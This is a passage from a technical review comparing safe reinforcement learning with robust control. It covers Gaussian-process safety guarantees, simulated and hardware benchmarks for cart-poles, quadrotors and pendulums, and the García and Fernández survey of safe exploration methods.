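Both methods define safety as a limit on expected cost, so unlike the earlier methods, they don't guarantee safety in each state. In the race-car experiment by Vignola and colleagues, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a policy could count as safe even if the car gently touched a tyre. Both groups name limits on individual states as future work.

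### Error bars that are too narrow

Every guarantee so far fails if the truth lies outside the error bars. The theory gives a safe width, and in the version used by Vignola and colleagues it is

$$\beta = B + \sqrt{2\big(\gamma_n + 1 + \log(d_x/\delta)\big)}$$

where $\gamma_n$ measures how much the data could reveal about the function. With $B = 1$, $\gamma_n = 10$, one state variable and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is 6.3. Berkenkamp and colleagues and Koller and colleagues both used 2 in their experiments because they found the theoretical width too conservative. A width of 2 covers each state separately with about 95 per cent probability, but the safety proofs need the bars to hold at many states together. The simulated systems stayed safe anyway, which suggests that the theoretical width is pessimistic for them but proves nothing about other systems.

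Fisac and colleagues respond by checking the error bars during operation. The filter recalculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound used to compute $V$. If that probability falls below a threshold, the filter takes over even when $V$ is positive. Suppose the disturbance originally had a 99.7 per cent probability of lying within the bound, and new measurements move the estimate to the bound's edge. The probability then drops to about one half, and the filter steers the system back to safer states. When they pointed a fan at the quadrotor, this check made it retreat. They also show that without the check, the same airflow can drive it into the ground.

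They also prove that the error bars don't have to be right everywhere. Many contours of constant $V$ lie between the current state and the limits, and if the error bars are correct along just one of them, the safe policy can keep the system from crossing it. But estimating the probability that they are correct along a whole contour requires a joint calculation over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points. A faster check uses only the current state and doesn't guarantee safety globally. It also uses the same kernel as the original error bars, so a badly chosen kernel can make both wrong.

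### Smoothness that nobody has measured

In the small system, the designer knew that the slope of $g$ never exceeds 2. If the designer had guessed 1.5, the first two rounds would have extended the safe set to 0.52 and then to 1.02, beyond the true limit. A guess of 4 would have kept the set safe, but the learner would have needed nine rounds instead of three to pass 0.83.

Estimating the slope from data is even more dangerous. The slope of $x^2$ is at most 0.4 within 0.2 of zero. A learner that took 0.4 as the maximum slope everywhere would declare every state safe after its first measurement. Data from a safe region tend to come from the part of the system that is easiest to control, so a learner can infer little from them about where control becomes difficult.

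Koller and colleagues offer a second way to compute the ellipsoids, which uses only the slopes of known functions such as the prior model and the Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation. A computer can bound these slopes. The method still needs the assumption about the unknown function, because the error bars depend on the kernel and on the bound $B$. With a length scale of 0.3 instead of 1, for instance, the error bar at a distance of 0.1 from a measurement would be ±0.65 instead of ±0.2. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues also assume that the designer knows $B$.

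The best available reply comes from Fisac and colleagues, who argue that a robot's designer always has some approximate knowledge of its dynamics. If physics explains most of the motion, the unknown part is small, and even a generous bound on it leaves the robot room to learn. This argument is good for a quadrotor but much weaker for a system without a reliable physical model.

### Many state variables

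With $\tau = 0.01$, a grid for one state variable between −1 and 1 has 100 points. A grid for the 12 state variables of a freely flying quadrotor would have at least $10^{24}$. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where necessary, and note that the check doesn't have to run in real time because the learner can keep using an older certified policy. Reachability has the same difficulty. Fisac and colleagues point to methods that split a system into weakly connected parts, and in their experiments they let the learner control only vertical flight, which has two state variables.

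*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) speeds up the repeated calculations by updating the previous safe set instead of starting from scratch. In its simulations, the learning algorithm, the disturbance model and the safety calculation ran in parallel. Measurement noise sometimes shrank the safe set even though the disturbance hadn't changed.

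Predictive control needs no grid, since it examines only the states along its plan. But it has to solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step, and the Gaussian process slows it down as data accumulate, so Koller and colleagues kept at most 150 data points. Neural networks can handle far more data and larger states. Wendl and colleagues trained a controller from camera images, and the race car of Vignola and colleagues had 45 input numbers. But the designer has to trust that disagreement within an ensemble of networks measures error well, which no theorem guarantees.

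### Safe sets that stop growing

Even correct error bars can be too wide for the safe set to grow. If measurements in the small system were accurate only to ±0.16, the value at 0.2 could be as high as 0.20, and the safe set would never grow. At ±0.1, the set would grow to 0.89 and stop. The learner can reduce random noise by averaging repeated measurements, but averaging doesn't remove a constant sensor error.

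A learner may also stop because nothing rewards it for gathering the data it needs. Wendl and colleagues point out that the best policy can lie outside the set of policies the learner can initially certify. A learner that seeks only reward within this set may never collect the measurements that would enlarge it. Their exploration bonus and the exploration condition of Vignola and colleagues both address this problem.

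Neither helps if the safe region consists of separate parts. Imagine a drone that can fly safely near the ground and high above it, with a layer of violent wind in between. Vignola and colleagues promise a nearly optimal policy only among those the learner can reach from its initial policies through a continuous series of safe ones. A predictive controller could cross a thin layer if it had a certified route back to safety at every step. If the layer is too thick, more data from below won't help, and someone who knows that the air above is safe has to take the drone there.

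## How do the two traditions compare when tested on the same tasks?

Researchers tested most of these methods on tasks they chose themselves, so the results don't show whether a controller from one field would beat a policy from the other. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a set of simulated tasks that both fields can use. It gives a control engineer the equations of motion and the limits, and a reinforcement learner states and rewards. One task is the cart-pole, in which a cart on a rail has to balance a pole hinged to it. In another, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has to follow a path in a vertical plane.

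### What each method knew

| Method | Knowledge of the dynamics before learning | Learns from data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear quadratic regulator | equations with the true parameters, or with wrong ones | no |
| GP-MPC, predictive control with a Gaussian process | equations with wrong parameters | yes |
| Barrier-function filter | equations with wrong parameters | yes |
| PPO and SAC, two model-free methods | none | yes |
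| PPO with a safety layer | none, but it first learns how actions affect the limits | yes |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. SAC (soft actor-critic) is an actor-critic method that also rewards randomness in the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe the wrong parameters as "overestimated by 150%", by which they probably mean 1.5 times the true values, as in a related experiment by Brunke and colleagues.

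PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match an untrained GP-MPC. GP-MPC reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. With enough training, both model-free methods caught up on the cart-pole, and PPO also caught up on the quadrotor. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the prior model, which was useful even with wrong parameters.

The safety results were similar. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC and the barrier-function filter needed far fewer examples than PPO with a safety layer to reduce the time spent outside the limits. After training, the three were about equally safe, while plain PPO still broke the limits more often than GP-MPC or the filter. In one quadrotor task, the prescribed path ran outside the limits, so the controller had to give up either accuracy or safety. GP-MPC stayed within the limits, but PPO with the safety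 layer did not fully do so.

Brunke and colleagues gave a predictive controller a quadrotor model with 1.5 times the true mass and moment of inertia. The model underestimated how quickly full thrust would move the drone, which soon crossed a position limit. With 800 recorded transitions, or 80 seconds of data, GP-MPC corrected the model well enough to respect the limit. Each of their reinforcement learning methods used more than nine hours of simulated experience, but on a cart-pole, so the two figures can't be compared directly. These methods also broke limits many times during those nine hours, although a penalty near the limit or a safety layer made violations much rarer than under plain PPO. When the same researchers put a predictive safety filter with its own model behind a mediocre model-free PPO policy, the cart stayed within its limits.

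### When the system changes

Yuan and colleagues also changed the length of the pole after training. The regulator and GP-MPC lost less performance than the model-free policies, perhaps because even an inexact model carries over to similar systems. Training PPO on poles of random length made it more robust. Another policy, trained against an adversary that disturbed its inputs, resisted input noise but coped less well with a changed pole. As in robust control, the training protected the policies mainly against the kind of error that the designer had included.

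Training against adversaries does not always make a learned policy more robust. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, applied noise, steady pushes, short knocks and periodic forces to four learned cart-pole policies, two of which had trained against adversaries. Plain PPO was often at least as robust as those two, and it withstood a steady push of about 5 newtons on the cart, well beyond what the others could take. A fifth policy, with a safety layer, did badly even without disturbances because the layer could enforce only one limit at a time. The scoring was also misleading in places. Under strong pushes, SAC dropped the pole quickly, and its short runs gave it a better score than policies that lasted longer.

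### Counting cost instead of failures

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use other benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) offered simulated robots that earn reward for reaching goals, pushing boxes or pressing buttons, and incur a cost when they touch hazards. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move from simulators to the real world, where mistakes during learning do harm. The benchmark therefore compares algorithms by the cost they accumulate throughout training as well as by the final policy. Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is now widely used. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version with 1,000 steps per episode and a cost limit of 25. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a robot can spend 2.5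 per cent of an episode in a hazard and still count as safe.

Suppose two learners each train for ten million steps. The first is unsafe on 5 per cent of the first two million steps and never again. The second is unsafe on 0.5 per cent of steps throughout. The first ends with the safer policy, with a cost of 0 per episode compared with 5 for the second, but it took 100,000 unsafe steps during training, twice as many as the second. Both final policies are well within the limit of 25. A control engineer with a hard limit would reject both learners, because a single violation counts as failure.

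A robust controller passes the engineer's stricter test by proof, and the proof depends on the uncertainty set being correct. The total cost is a measurement that doesn't need this assumption, but it describes only the runs that took place. It also suits learners that start with no safe controller, because a pass-or-fail test would reject all of them in their first minutes and would not show which were improving.

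In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this type of benchmark to run on graphics processors, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each policy for 500 million steps and counted it as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25 at the end. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was safe in 23 of the 24 settings but earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O, which raises a penalty whenever the policy exceeds the limit, earned the highest reward of any safe method in eight settings but was unsafe in seven. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, was safe in three. No method was best in every setting. The comparison included no model-based methods, so it doesn't show how a predictive controller would have performed.

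*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests a stricter approach on Safety-Gymnasium, placing a filter between the learner and the robot. It proves that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce the learner's eventual performance. In the experiments, approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and rewards matched or exceeded those of the usual constrained methods. Unsafe exploration is therefore avoidable in these tasks if a suitable filter can be built.

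### Equal effort for both sides

Much of the difference between two controllers can come from how much effort their designers put into each. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, compared PPO with a geometric controller, a formula that computes the acceleration a drone needs and then the tilt and thrust that produce it. They found that earlier studies had favoured learning in three ways. Those studies had trained the policy on an explicit objective but tuned the controller's gains by hand, often tuned those gains for hovering instead of the actual task, and left out the controller's terms that account for where the path goes next.

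With these differences removed, the gap was much smaller. Over 1,000 simulated flights, a plain quadrotor's average position error was 0.119 metres with the learned policy and 0.158 metres with the geometric controller. With an arm attached, the errors were 0.118 and 0.136 metres, and the geometric controller scored slightly higher on the objective that both had optimised. The learned policy recovered faster from a bad start, but only the geometric controller's error went to zero.

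The faster recovery can determine whether the drone completes a task. When it had to catch a ball within 1.09 seconds, the best learned policy succeeded every time, while the geometric controller succeeded in 37 per cent of attempts. With 1.99 seconds, the learned policy succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts and the geometric controller in 97 per cent.

Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons within each field. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller...*, Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) gave four classical controllers the same number of candidate settings, and one moved from last place to first. Its lead partly depended on a wider search range for one gain. On the learning side, Tomilin and colleagues changed a general PPO setting unrelated to safety. On one task, this raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about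 81, putting them ahead of the previous leader.

Comparisons of the two traditions often leave out robust control. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most direct comparisons with a known model favour predictive control, with costs lower by under 4 per cent in two studies and by 16 per cent in another. Some studies with poor models favour reinforcement learning, but according to the survey, they do not implement robust control techniques. These studies show that a trained policy can outperform a controller that relies on an inaccurate model, but they don't show how it would compare with a controller designed to handle model error.

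### On real machines

The AI Olympics is a robotics competition in which a motor at one of two joints must swing a double pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor is at the shoulder in the pendubot and at the elbow in the acrobot, the harder of the two. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) reports on the second edition, in which all four finalists used reinforcement learning. MC-PILCO learned a model from recordings of the real pendulum and trained its policy on that model. The other three used model-free methods and trained in a simulator. The robustness score is the share of simulated swing-ups that succeed despite wrong parameters, noise, delays and other disturbances. The trials on the real pendulum included random pushes.

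| Method | Acrobot, simulated robustness | Acrobot, real successes | Pendubot, simulated robustness | Pendubot, real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 10 of 10 | 0.61 | 10 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.91 | 10 of 10 |
| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 0.77 | 7 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0 of 10 | 0.79 | 2 of 10 |

MC-PILCO had the lowest score in simulation and the best record on the real machine, but its team retrained it on real data in between. The other three methods are more informative, because on the acrobot they had almost the same simulated robustness but succeeded 8, 1 and 0 times. The EvolSAC team could not attend and did not adjust its policy on site. The robustness score covers many variations of the simulator, but it was a poor guide to which policies would work on the real machine.

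There were also few trials, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The task set no limits that the pendulum had to stay within, so it tested robustness more than safety.

Turcato, Calì and colleagues entered MC-PILCO again in the third edition. In *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they stress that it needs little data compared with model-free methods. In the fourth edition, in 2026, teams were not given the pendulum's parameters and could develop their controllers on hardware they accessed remotely. *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming with Structure-Exploiting ADMM* (2026) describes an entry that used predictive control, so the fourth edition at least allows the comparison that the second edition's final did not.

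Two drone studies tested their controllers on hardware. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) transferred a learned policy to a real quadrotor that changes shape in mid-air, and compared it with predictive control. The policy rejected small disturbances more reliably and recovered from a partial motor failure without receiving any information about it, but predictive control recovered from large disturbances that the policy could not handle. The study leaves full experimental characterisation of disturbance rejection to future work. *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) flew a small quadrotor using a predictive controller whose Gaussian processes had been trained only in simulation. The quadrotor stayed within its position limit, although its tracking errors were larger than in the simulator.

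A simulation can also easily omit conditions that hardware adds, such as computation delays. Dao and colleagues measured how long predictive controllers took to compute their commands and replayed these delays in the simulator. Three of the four versions failed with the delays of a desktop computer, and all four failed with those of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Capping the solver at 100 iterations let the controllers compute every command on time.

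### The model inside the simulator

Charts of data efficiency include only the data used once learning starts. They leave out the work of deriving the equations for GP-MPC, choosing its kernel and writing down the limits. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a model-free learner needed about 1,000 seconds of data to make up for not having that knowledge, but this figure would be different for another robot or another error in the parameters. The equations for a pole on a cart are in textbooks, but those for a robot hand that handles wet cloth might take longer to derive than it would take to collect all the data a model-free learner needs.

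The model-free learner also has unrecorded help. Its nine hours of experience came from a simulator, and somebody had to program the same physics into it. If the simulator is also the test system, the learner trains on an exact model, while GP-MPC starts with a model in which the drone is 50 per cent too heavy. The learner can't inspect the exact model's equations, but it can sample the model as often as needed. Kunapuli and colleagues trained their policy on 200 million steps, equivalent to more than three weeks of flight, in about half an hour.

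They also measured how much the policy relied on its simulator. They trained or tuned both controllers with simple rigid-body physics, then tested them in a simulation with motor delays and thrust limits:

| Controller | Error after training with simple physics | Error after training with realistic physics |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.86 m | 0.16 m |
| Geometric controller | 0.23 m | 0.18 m |

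The model-free policy depended more on a correct model than the geometric controller did. The geometric controller had only eight gains to adjust, so it probably could not fit the details of the wrong simulator as closely.

Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, argues that training in simulation is a form of optimal control, because the designer still minimises a cost subject to dynamics but leaves the equations to the simulator. He writes that nobody knows how accurate the simulator has to be, because feedback hides some model errors and amplifies others, and it is usually impossible to tell in advance which ones matter. Measurement cannot settle the question either, because an expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers switched on, which makes its records as ambiguous as those of the small system under a fixed control law.

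### A driver and an engineer

*The driver and the engineer* (2020), by Doyle and colleagues, proposes dividing the work between the two traditions. It compares reinforcement learning, which focuses on expected performance, to a racing driver, and robust control to the engineer who builds the car. Even if a learned policy controls the machine, robust control can help choose and place the sensors, motors and computers, and diagnose what happens when a part fails. The paper suggests that this may already be robust control's greater practical contribution, since its theorems show what no controller could achieve with a given machine.

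A variant of the small system shows what such a theorem offers. Let $x' = 2x + u + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$, a limit of $|x| \le 1$ and a sensor whose readings arrive $d$ steps late. When the controller acts, it can't yet know the effects of the last $d$ disturbances or of the one about to come. In the worst case, the state therefore reaches at least

$$0.1\,(1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^d)$$

from zero. This is 0.7 for a delay of two steps and 1.5 for three. With the slower sensor, no policy can guarantee the limit, even with a perfect model and unlimited training. A learner would simply keep failing, and its records wouldn't show whether it needed more data or a better sensor.

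The racing analogy is persuasive about how to design the machine. It is less helpful about what should have final control while the machine runs, because a safety filter can overrule a learned policy at every step, but a racing engineer can't take the wheel.

Recht is sceptical of both traditions. In *At least it's an ethos?*, he points out that optimal control over a long horizon is intractable for most realistic problems, so a learner that is said to optimise is doing something else, which nobody has characterised. A design meant only to minimise cost achieves that but is fragile, because someone has to think of everything else that matters and write it into the cost or the constraints. Robust control does account for model error, but it is difficult and computationally demanding, and few students learn it. His argument explains why an optimiser's output isn't trustworthy by itself, but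 the engineering practice he relies on instead would be a slow way to discover that the sensor above can never be good enough.

### The case for simulation

Others hope, with good reason, that enough training in simulation will make most of this unnecessary. Crashes in a simulator are harmless, so safety and exploration don't conflict during training. Simulated data are easy enough to generate that needing a thousand times more hardly matters. A simulator can also include contact, cameras and other complications for which nobody has a usable robust control theory.

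The main answer to model error is domain randomisation, which varies masses, friction or delays between training runs so that the policy has to work across a range of systems. Brunke and colleagues describe this range as an approximate uncertainty set. Unlike a worst-case design, such a policy need not become more conservative as the range grows. When Kunapuli and colleagues widened the range from zero to 40 per cent, the learned policy's error on moderately varied drones fell slightly, from 0.124 to 0.113 metres, while the geometric controller's rose from 0.163 to 0.216. A policy with memory can also identify the system it is controlling. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy to infer a drone's dynamics in flight and reports robust tracking under varied conditions.

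Learned policies have also beaten human pilots in drone races, and Brunke and colleagues cite a quadrotor that learned to fly from images only in randomised simulations and then avoided collisions better in the real world. Benchmarks also still rely on simulation. Safety Gym's designers expected training to move out of the simulator, but seven years later Tomilin and colleagues built a faster simulator.

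Simulation is also good for finding rare failures. In a million random runs, a tester will almost certainly see a failure that occurs once in 100,000, which no hardware trial could match. But that frequency depends on the distribution of parameters that the designer chose. Recht asks what the right distribution of friction coefficients would be, and a tester cannot find out by running more simulations. A policy that does well on average may also fail for an unlucky combination of parameters. Training on the hardest cases reduces this risk. The designer then faces the worst-case problem of robust control, again limited to effects that the simulator includes.

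In practice, developers deploy the robot, see what goes wrong, improve the simulator and train again. Recht concedes, with some irony, that this has worked well so far. The method is reasonable for a warehouse robot that sometimes drops a parcel. For a passenger aircraft, designers have to prevent even the first failure, so they can't rely on failures in service to find out what the simulator lacked.

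## How have surveys organised safe reinforcement learning?

Designers looking for a safe reinforcement learning method must search a large and disorderly literature. Brunke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that publications on the subject had grown from tens to over a thousand in just a few years. Most of that growth came after the 2015 survey by García and Fernández, who found no established way of classifying the methods and proposed one. Researchers still use their classification, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) refers readers to it for safe reinforcement learning.

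García and Fernández define the field as learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where "it is important to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. This definition is broad enough to include a learner that damages machines in training but operates safely afterwards, and one whose designer never wrote down a constraint. The harm need not be physical. One of their examples is a system that Abe and colleagues deployed at New York State's tax department, which learned how to collect debts within legal, business and resource limits.

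García and Fernández divide the methods into two branches. Methods in the first branch change what the program optimises, using worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained or financial criteria. Methods in the second keep the objective and change how the program explores, using either outside knowledge or a measure of risk. García and Fernández concede that changing the objective also changes the exploration. They also concede that constrained criteria keep the original objective and only restrict the permitted policies, but they still put these criteria in the first branch.

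Their recurring example for the second branch is the helicopter task of the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition, in which a program had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering and received a very large negative reward for a crash. Programs usually explore by taking a random action with some small probability. If a program sends ten commands per second and each has a 10% chance of being random, the helicopter receives one random command per second on average and may crash constantly.

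### Starting from a teacher's knowledge

The simplest remedy is to give the program some initial knowledge. José Antonio Martín H. and Javier de Lope won the helicopter competition this way. They evolved a population of neural networks, keeping the ones that flew best and varying them at random. The first generation included networks that imitated controllers known not to crash, and the algorithm allowed only slight changes to them. Other researchers calculate the initial $Q$-values from recorded demonstrations, or transfer them from a related task. In grid worlds, good initial $Q$-values greatly reduced how often a program hit obstacles.

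The competition result is limited evidence for safe learning, because the organisers scored performance after learning. García and Fernández infer that the winner must also have crashed less, since crashes reduce reward so much. They also point out that a good start protects the helicopter only for a while. Exploration eventually leads the program to states the teacher never visited, where it has no information about how to act.

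Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng made fuller use of a teacher. The teacher flies the helicopter while a computer records the states and actions. The computer fits a model of the dynamics to these records, computes a good policy for the model offline, and only then tries it on the real system. This removes random exploration, and the resulting policy can fly better than the teacher.

In control terms, this is system identification followed by nominal control. A very consistent pilot is a poor source of demonstrations, for the same reason that a fixed control law is a poor source of data. García and Fernández add that the policy depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and that it is unclear what the program should do in a state that no demonstration covered.

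### Asking for help

Some methods keep a teacher available while the program learns. These teacher-advice methods are the largest group in the survey, with 11 of the 30 entries in its main table of methods. The teacher may be a person or a simple controller and doesn't have to be an expert. The methods differ in who decides when the teacher steps in.

In Jeffery Clouse's 1997 method, the program asks for help when all its actions have similar $Q$-values, on the theory that it hasn't yet learned which one is best. This works badly in mazes. If the exit is ten steps away and the discount factor is 0.99, a step in the right direction is worth $0.99^9 \approx 0.914$, and a step in the wrong direction, which adds two moves, is worth $0.99^{11} \approx 0.895$. These values differ by only 2 per cent, so the program would keep asking for help even after it had learned the maze perfectly.

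García and Fernández, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), let the program ask for help when it is in unfamiliar territory. It first imitates a safe but mediocre baseline controller and stores what it did as a list of cases, each with a state, an action and a value. It then explores by adding small random changes to the stored actions. At every step, it measures the distance $d$ from the present state $s$ to each stored state $s_j$ and computes a risk:

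$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s, s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program acts by itself when the risk is 0, and the baseline controller takes over when the risk is 1, until the state is familiar again. For example, if the stored cases lie 0, 0.2 and 0.4 metres from the hovering point and $\theta$ is 0.15, the program flies by itself at 0.5 metres and the baseline controller takes over at 0.6.

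The designer sets the level of risk by choosing the size of the random changes. Without random changes, the helicopter never crashes, but the program never finds anything better than the baseline. Larger changes uncover more behaviour and cause more damage. García and Fernández tested the method on the helicopter, parking a car, balancing a pole, and running a simulated company that could go bankrupt.

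The method resembles a safety filter, but it checks whether a state is familiar rather than whether it is safe. If an unfamiliar state is harmless, the program follows the teacher unnecessarily. Getting help too late is more serious, and this can happen because the helicopter may already be beyond rescue when it first enters an unfamiliar state. The distance to stored cases doesn't measure how much room the helicopter needs to brake. In their survey, García and Fernández acknowledge that the teacher may take over too late. In 2013, they and Daniel Acera replaced the step from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, so that the program becomes more likely to follow the teacher as it approaches the edge of the familiar region. Help then tends to come earlier, but there is no proof that it comes early enough.

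The distance also depends on the choice of units because it combines metres with metres per second. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour would change which states count as familiar unless the designer rescaled the variables. García and Fernández used tasks in which Euclidean distance had already worked and did not investigate learned distance measures.

In other methods, the teacher decides when to intervene. Vidal and colleagues gave a person a wireless joystick to punish the robot, steer it to a suitable place, and then let it continue. In a program by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, learning pauses for 1.5 seconds before each step so that a person can send advice. That is far too slow for controlling a helicopter. García and Fernández object that the same person may intervene in one situation but not in a very similar one. Constant supervision may also take too much time or money.

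Rosenstein and Barto avoid a strict handover by mixing the two actions:

$$a = k\,a_{\text{learner}} + (1-k)\,a_{\text{teacher}}$$

The learner has full control at $k = 1$ and the teacher has full control at $k = 0$. Values in between mix their actions, and the mixture can be worse than either action alone. If the teacher steers left to avoid a tree and the learner steers equally far right, $k = 0.5$ takes the vehicle straight into the tree.

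### Avoiding surprises

Risk-directed exploration needs no teacher. Gehring and Precup start from the temporal-difference error $\delta$, which is the gap between the value the program expected and what it found one step later, namely the reward plus the discounted value of the new state. They call an action controllable if these errors are small, and update its controllability $C$ after every step with a step size $\alpha'$:

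$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\big(|\delta| + C(s,a)\big)$$

In the long run, $C$ settles near the negative of the average error size. The program picks the action with the highest $Q + wC$, where the designer chooses the weight $w$. Suppose one action has a $Q$-value of 10 and an average error size of 1, and another has a $Q$-value of 11 and an average error size of 4. With $w = 0.5$, their scores are 9.5 and 9, so the program picks the first action, which is more predictable. Gehring and Precup applied this method successfully to the helicopter. A related method by Edith Law measures how unpredictable an action's outcome is and combines that measure with the action's expected return.

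García and Fernández note that such methods avoid risk only after they have learned about it. If $C$ starts at zero, an action that the program has never tried looks perfectly controllable, so the program has to meet an unexpected outcome, perhaps a fatal one, before it becomes cautious. The error also measures how unexpected an outcome is rather than how dangerous it is. Once the program has learned that an action always causes a crash, the error falls to zero, and only the low $Q$-value keeps the program away.

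### Low variance and high risk

Like surprise, variance is an unreliable measure of danger. Many risk-sensitive criteria penalise the variance of the return, but García and Fernández warn that a policy with a small variance can still be very dangerous. They cite an example from *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), in which Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, such as an explosion in a chemical plant.

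The example is a six-by-six grid. The 11 squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is at (2, 2), right beside them, and the other is at (6, 6), in the opposite corner. The robot moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.79 and slips in each of the other three directions with probability 0.07. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Entering an error state ends the run without penalty.

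Put the robot at (3, 2), with the goal on its left and an error state below it. One policy heads for the nearest goal and the other for the nearest error state. A rough calculation gives these figures:

| | Heads for the goal | Heads for the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ending in an error state | about 9% | over 90% |
| Expected return | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Variance of the return | 0.08 | 0.07 |
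| Worst possible return | 0 | 0 |

The suicidal policy is slightly safer than the other when measured by variance, because it fails so consistently. Geibel and Wysotzki find that all policies have the same worst outcome, since any policy can end up in an error state, so comparing worst cases doesn't identify the safer policy either.

A program that weighs variance against expected return would still head for the goal here, because the expected returns are so far apart. The example shows only that variance contains no information about the probability of an error, which the operator of a chemical plant has to limit.

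Geibel and Wysotzki limit the risk directly, requiring it to be at most 13 per cent from every square outside the error states. The policy with the highest expected return breaks this limit at two squares, (5, 2) and (2, 5). From (5, 2), the quickest route to a goal runs beside the edge for three steps. Each step has a 7 per cent chance of slipping into an error state, or about 20 per cent in total. Moving away from the edge first and then taking the longer route to the far goal reduces the risk to about 9 per cent.

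Their algorithm first learns the policy with the lowest risk. It then maximises $\xi V - \rho$, where $V$ is the value, $\rho$ is the risk and $\xi$ is a weight that starts at zero, and raises $\xi$ in small steps until the risk at some square would exceed the limit. In the grid, the weight stops at 0.64. Averaged over the starting squares, the policy with the lowest risk has a value of 0.442, only 4 per cent below the 0.46 of the policy with the highest return. If the program discounts errors in the same way as rewards, a weight of 0.64 is equivalent to a penalty of $1/0.64 \approx 1.6$ for each error. The algorithm works out this penalty from the acceptable risk, whereas a designer who picked a penalty directly would not know what risk it led to.

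### What the thirty methods have in common

The algorithm has to learn the risk $\rho$ from runs that end in error states. García and Fernández point out that a helicopter would have to crash repeatedly before the algorithm could estimate this risk well. They find the same problem in most methods that change the objective. These methods aim for a safe policy at the end of training, but during training the program learns to avoid danger only after encountering it.

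Methods that change the exploration can protect the machine from the first step, but most teacher-based methods use only the present state and may react too late. García and Fernández therefore suggest combining the two branches. A teacher would handle unfamiliar states early on, and a learned estimate of long-term risk would steer the program away from danger later. This was an open problem in 2015, and SOOPER now comes close to solving it with a cautious prior policy and a learned estimate of future cost.

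Their table also shows where researchers had concentrated their efforts. Of its 30 entries, 21 are model-free, six are model-based, two search directly among policies, and one uses a relational description of states and actions. Only nine handled problems in which both the states and the actions were continuous or very numerous, as in flying a helicopter, and eight of those nine relied on a teacher or other outside knowledge. The survey does not remark on this last figure, but it fits the argument that a learner without outside knowledge can recognise an irreversible danger only by entering it. A program can make every mistake once in a small grid world, but it could never get through them all when states and actions are continuous.

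The entries also differ in whether they define risk as variance, an error state, an unfamiliar state, the inability to return, or whatever worries a human supervisor. García and Fernández conclude that a common benchmark would be hard to design, because two methods can produce completely different policies that are both safe by their own standards. They want a risk measure that works for any task, and favour measures based on how well the program knows a state. Their own method uses such a measure, but the trouble with braking distances suggests that familiarity with a state is too weak a substitute for knowing the dynamics.

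They call building models of the dynamics "an open issue and a key ingredient" of progress, because a program with a model can predict what an action will do before taking it. But collecting data for the model is itself dangerous, which raises the exploration problem again. Much of the later work with Gaussian processes and safe sets addresses this problem.

Robust control researchers had long studied half of the problem, how to act safely on a model known to be wrong, but García and Fernández give their field only one sentence in the survey. After noting that errors in a learned model can be fatal on a physical machine, they write that the robust control community faces this problem, cite the 1996 textbook *Robust and Optimal Control* by Zhou, Doyle and Glover, and move on to robust MDPs. They do not discuss Lyapunov functions or tubes. The omission is understandable because they were surveying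 work within reinforcement learning, but it left readers with a list of open problems and little indication that another field had tools for some of them.

### Later surveys and their questions

Brunke and colleagues set out to close this gap. They divide the dynamics, the cost and the constraints each into a part known in advance and a part to be learned. For the dynamics, this reads

$$f = \bar f + \hat f$$

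where $\bar f$ is the nominal model and $\hat f$ is everything it gets wrong. A method then takes prior knowledge and data and returns a policy. They ask how much the designer knows beforehand and which of the three levels of safety the result reaches. One group of methods learns the uncertain dynamics in order to improve performance safely, another encourages safety in reinforcement learning, and a third certifies learned controllers.

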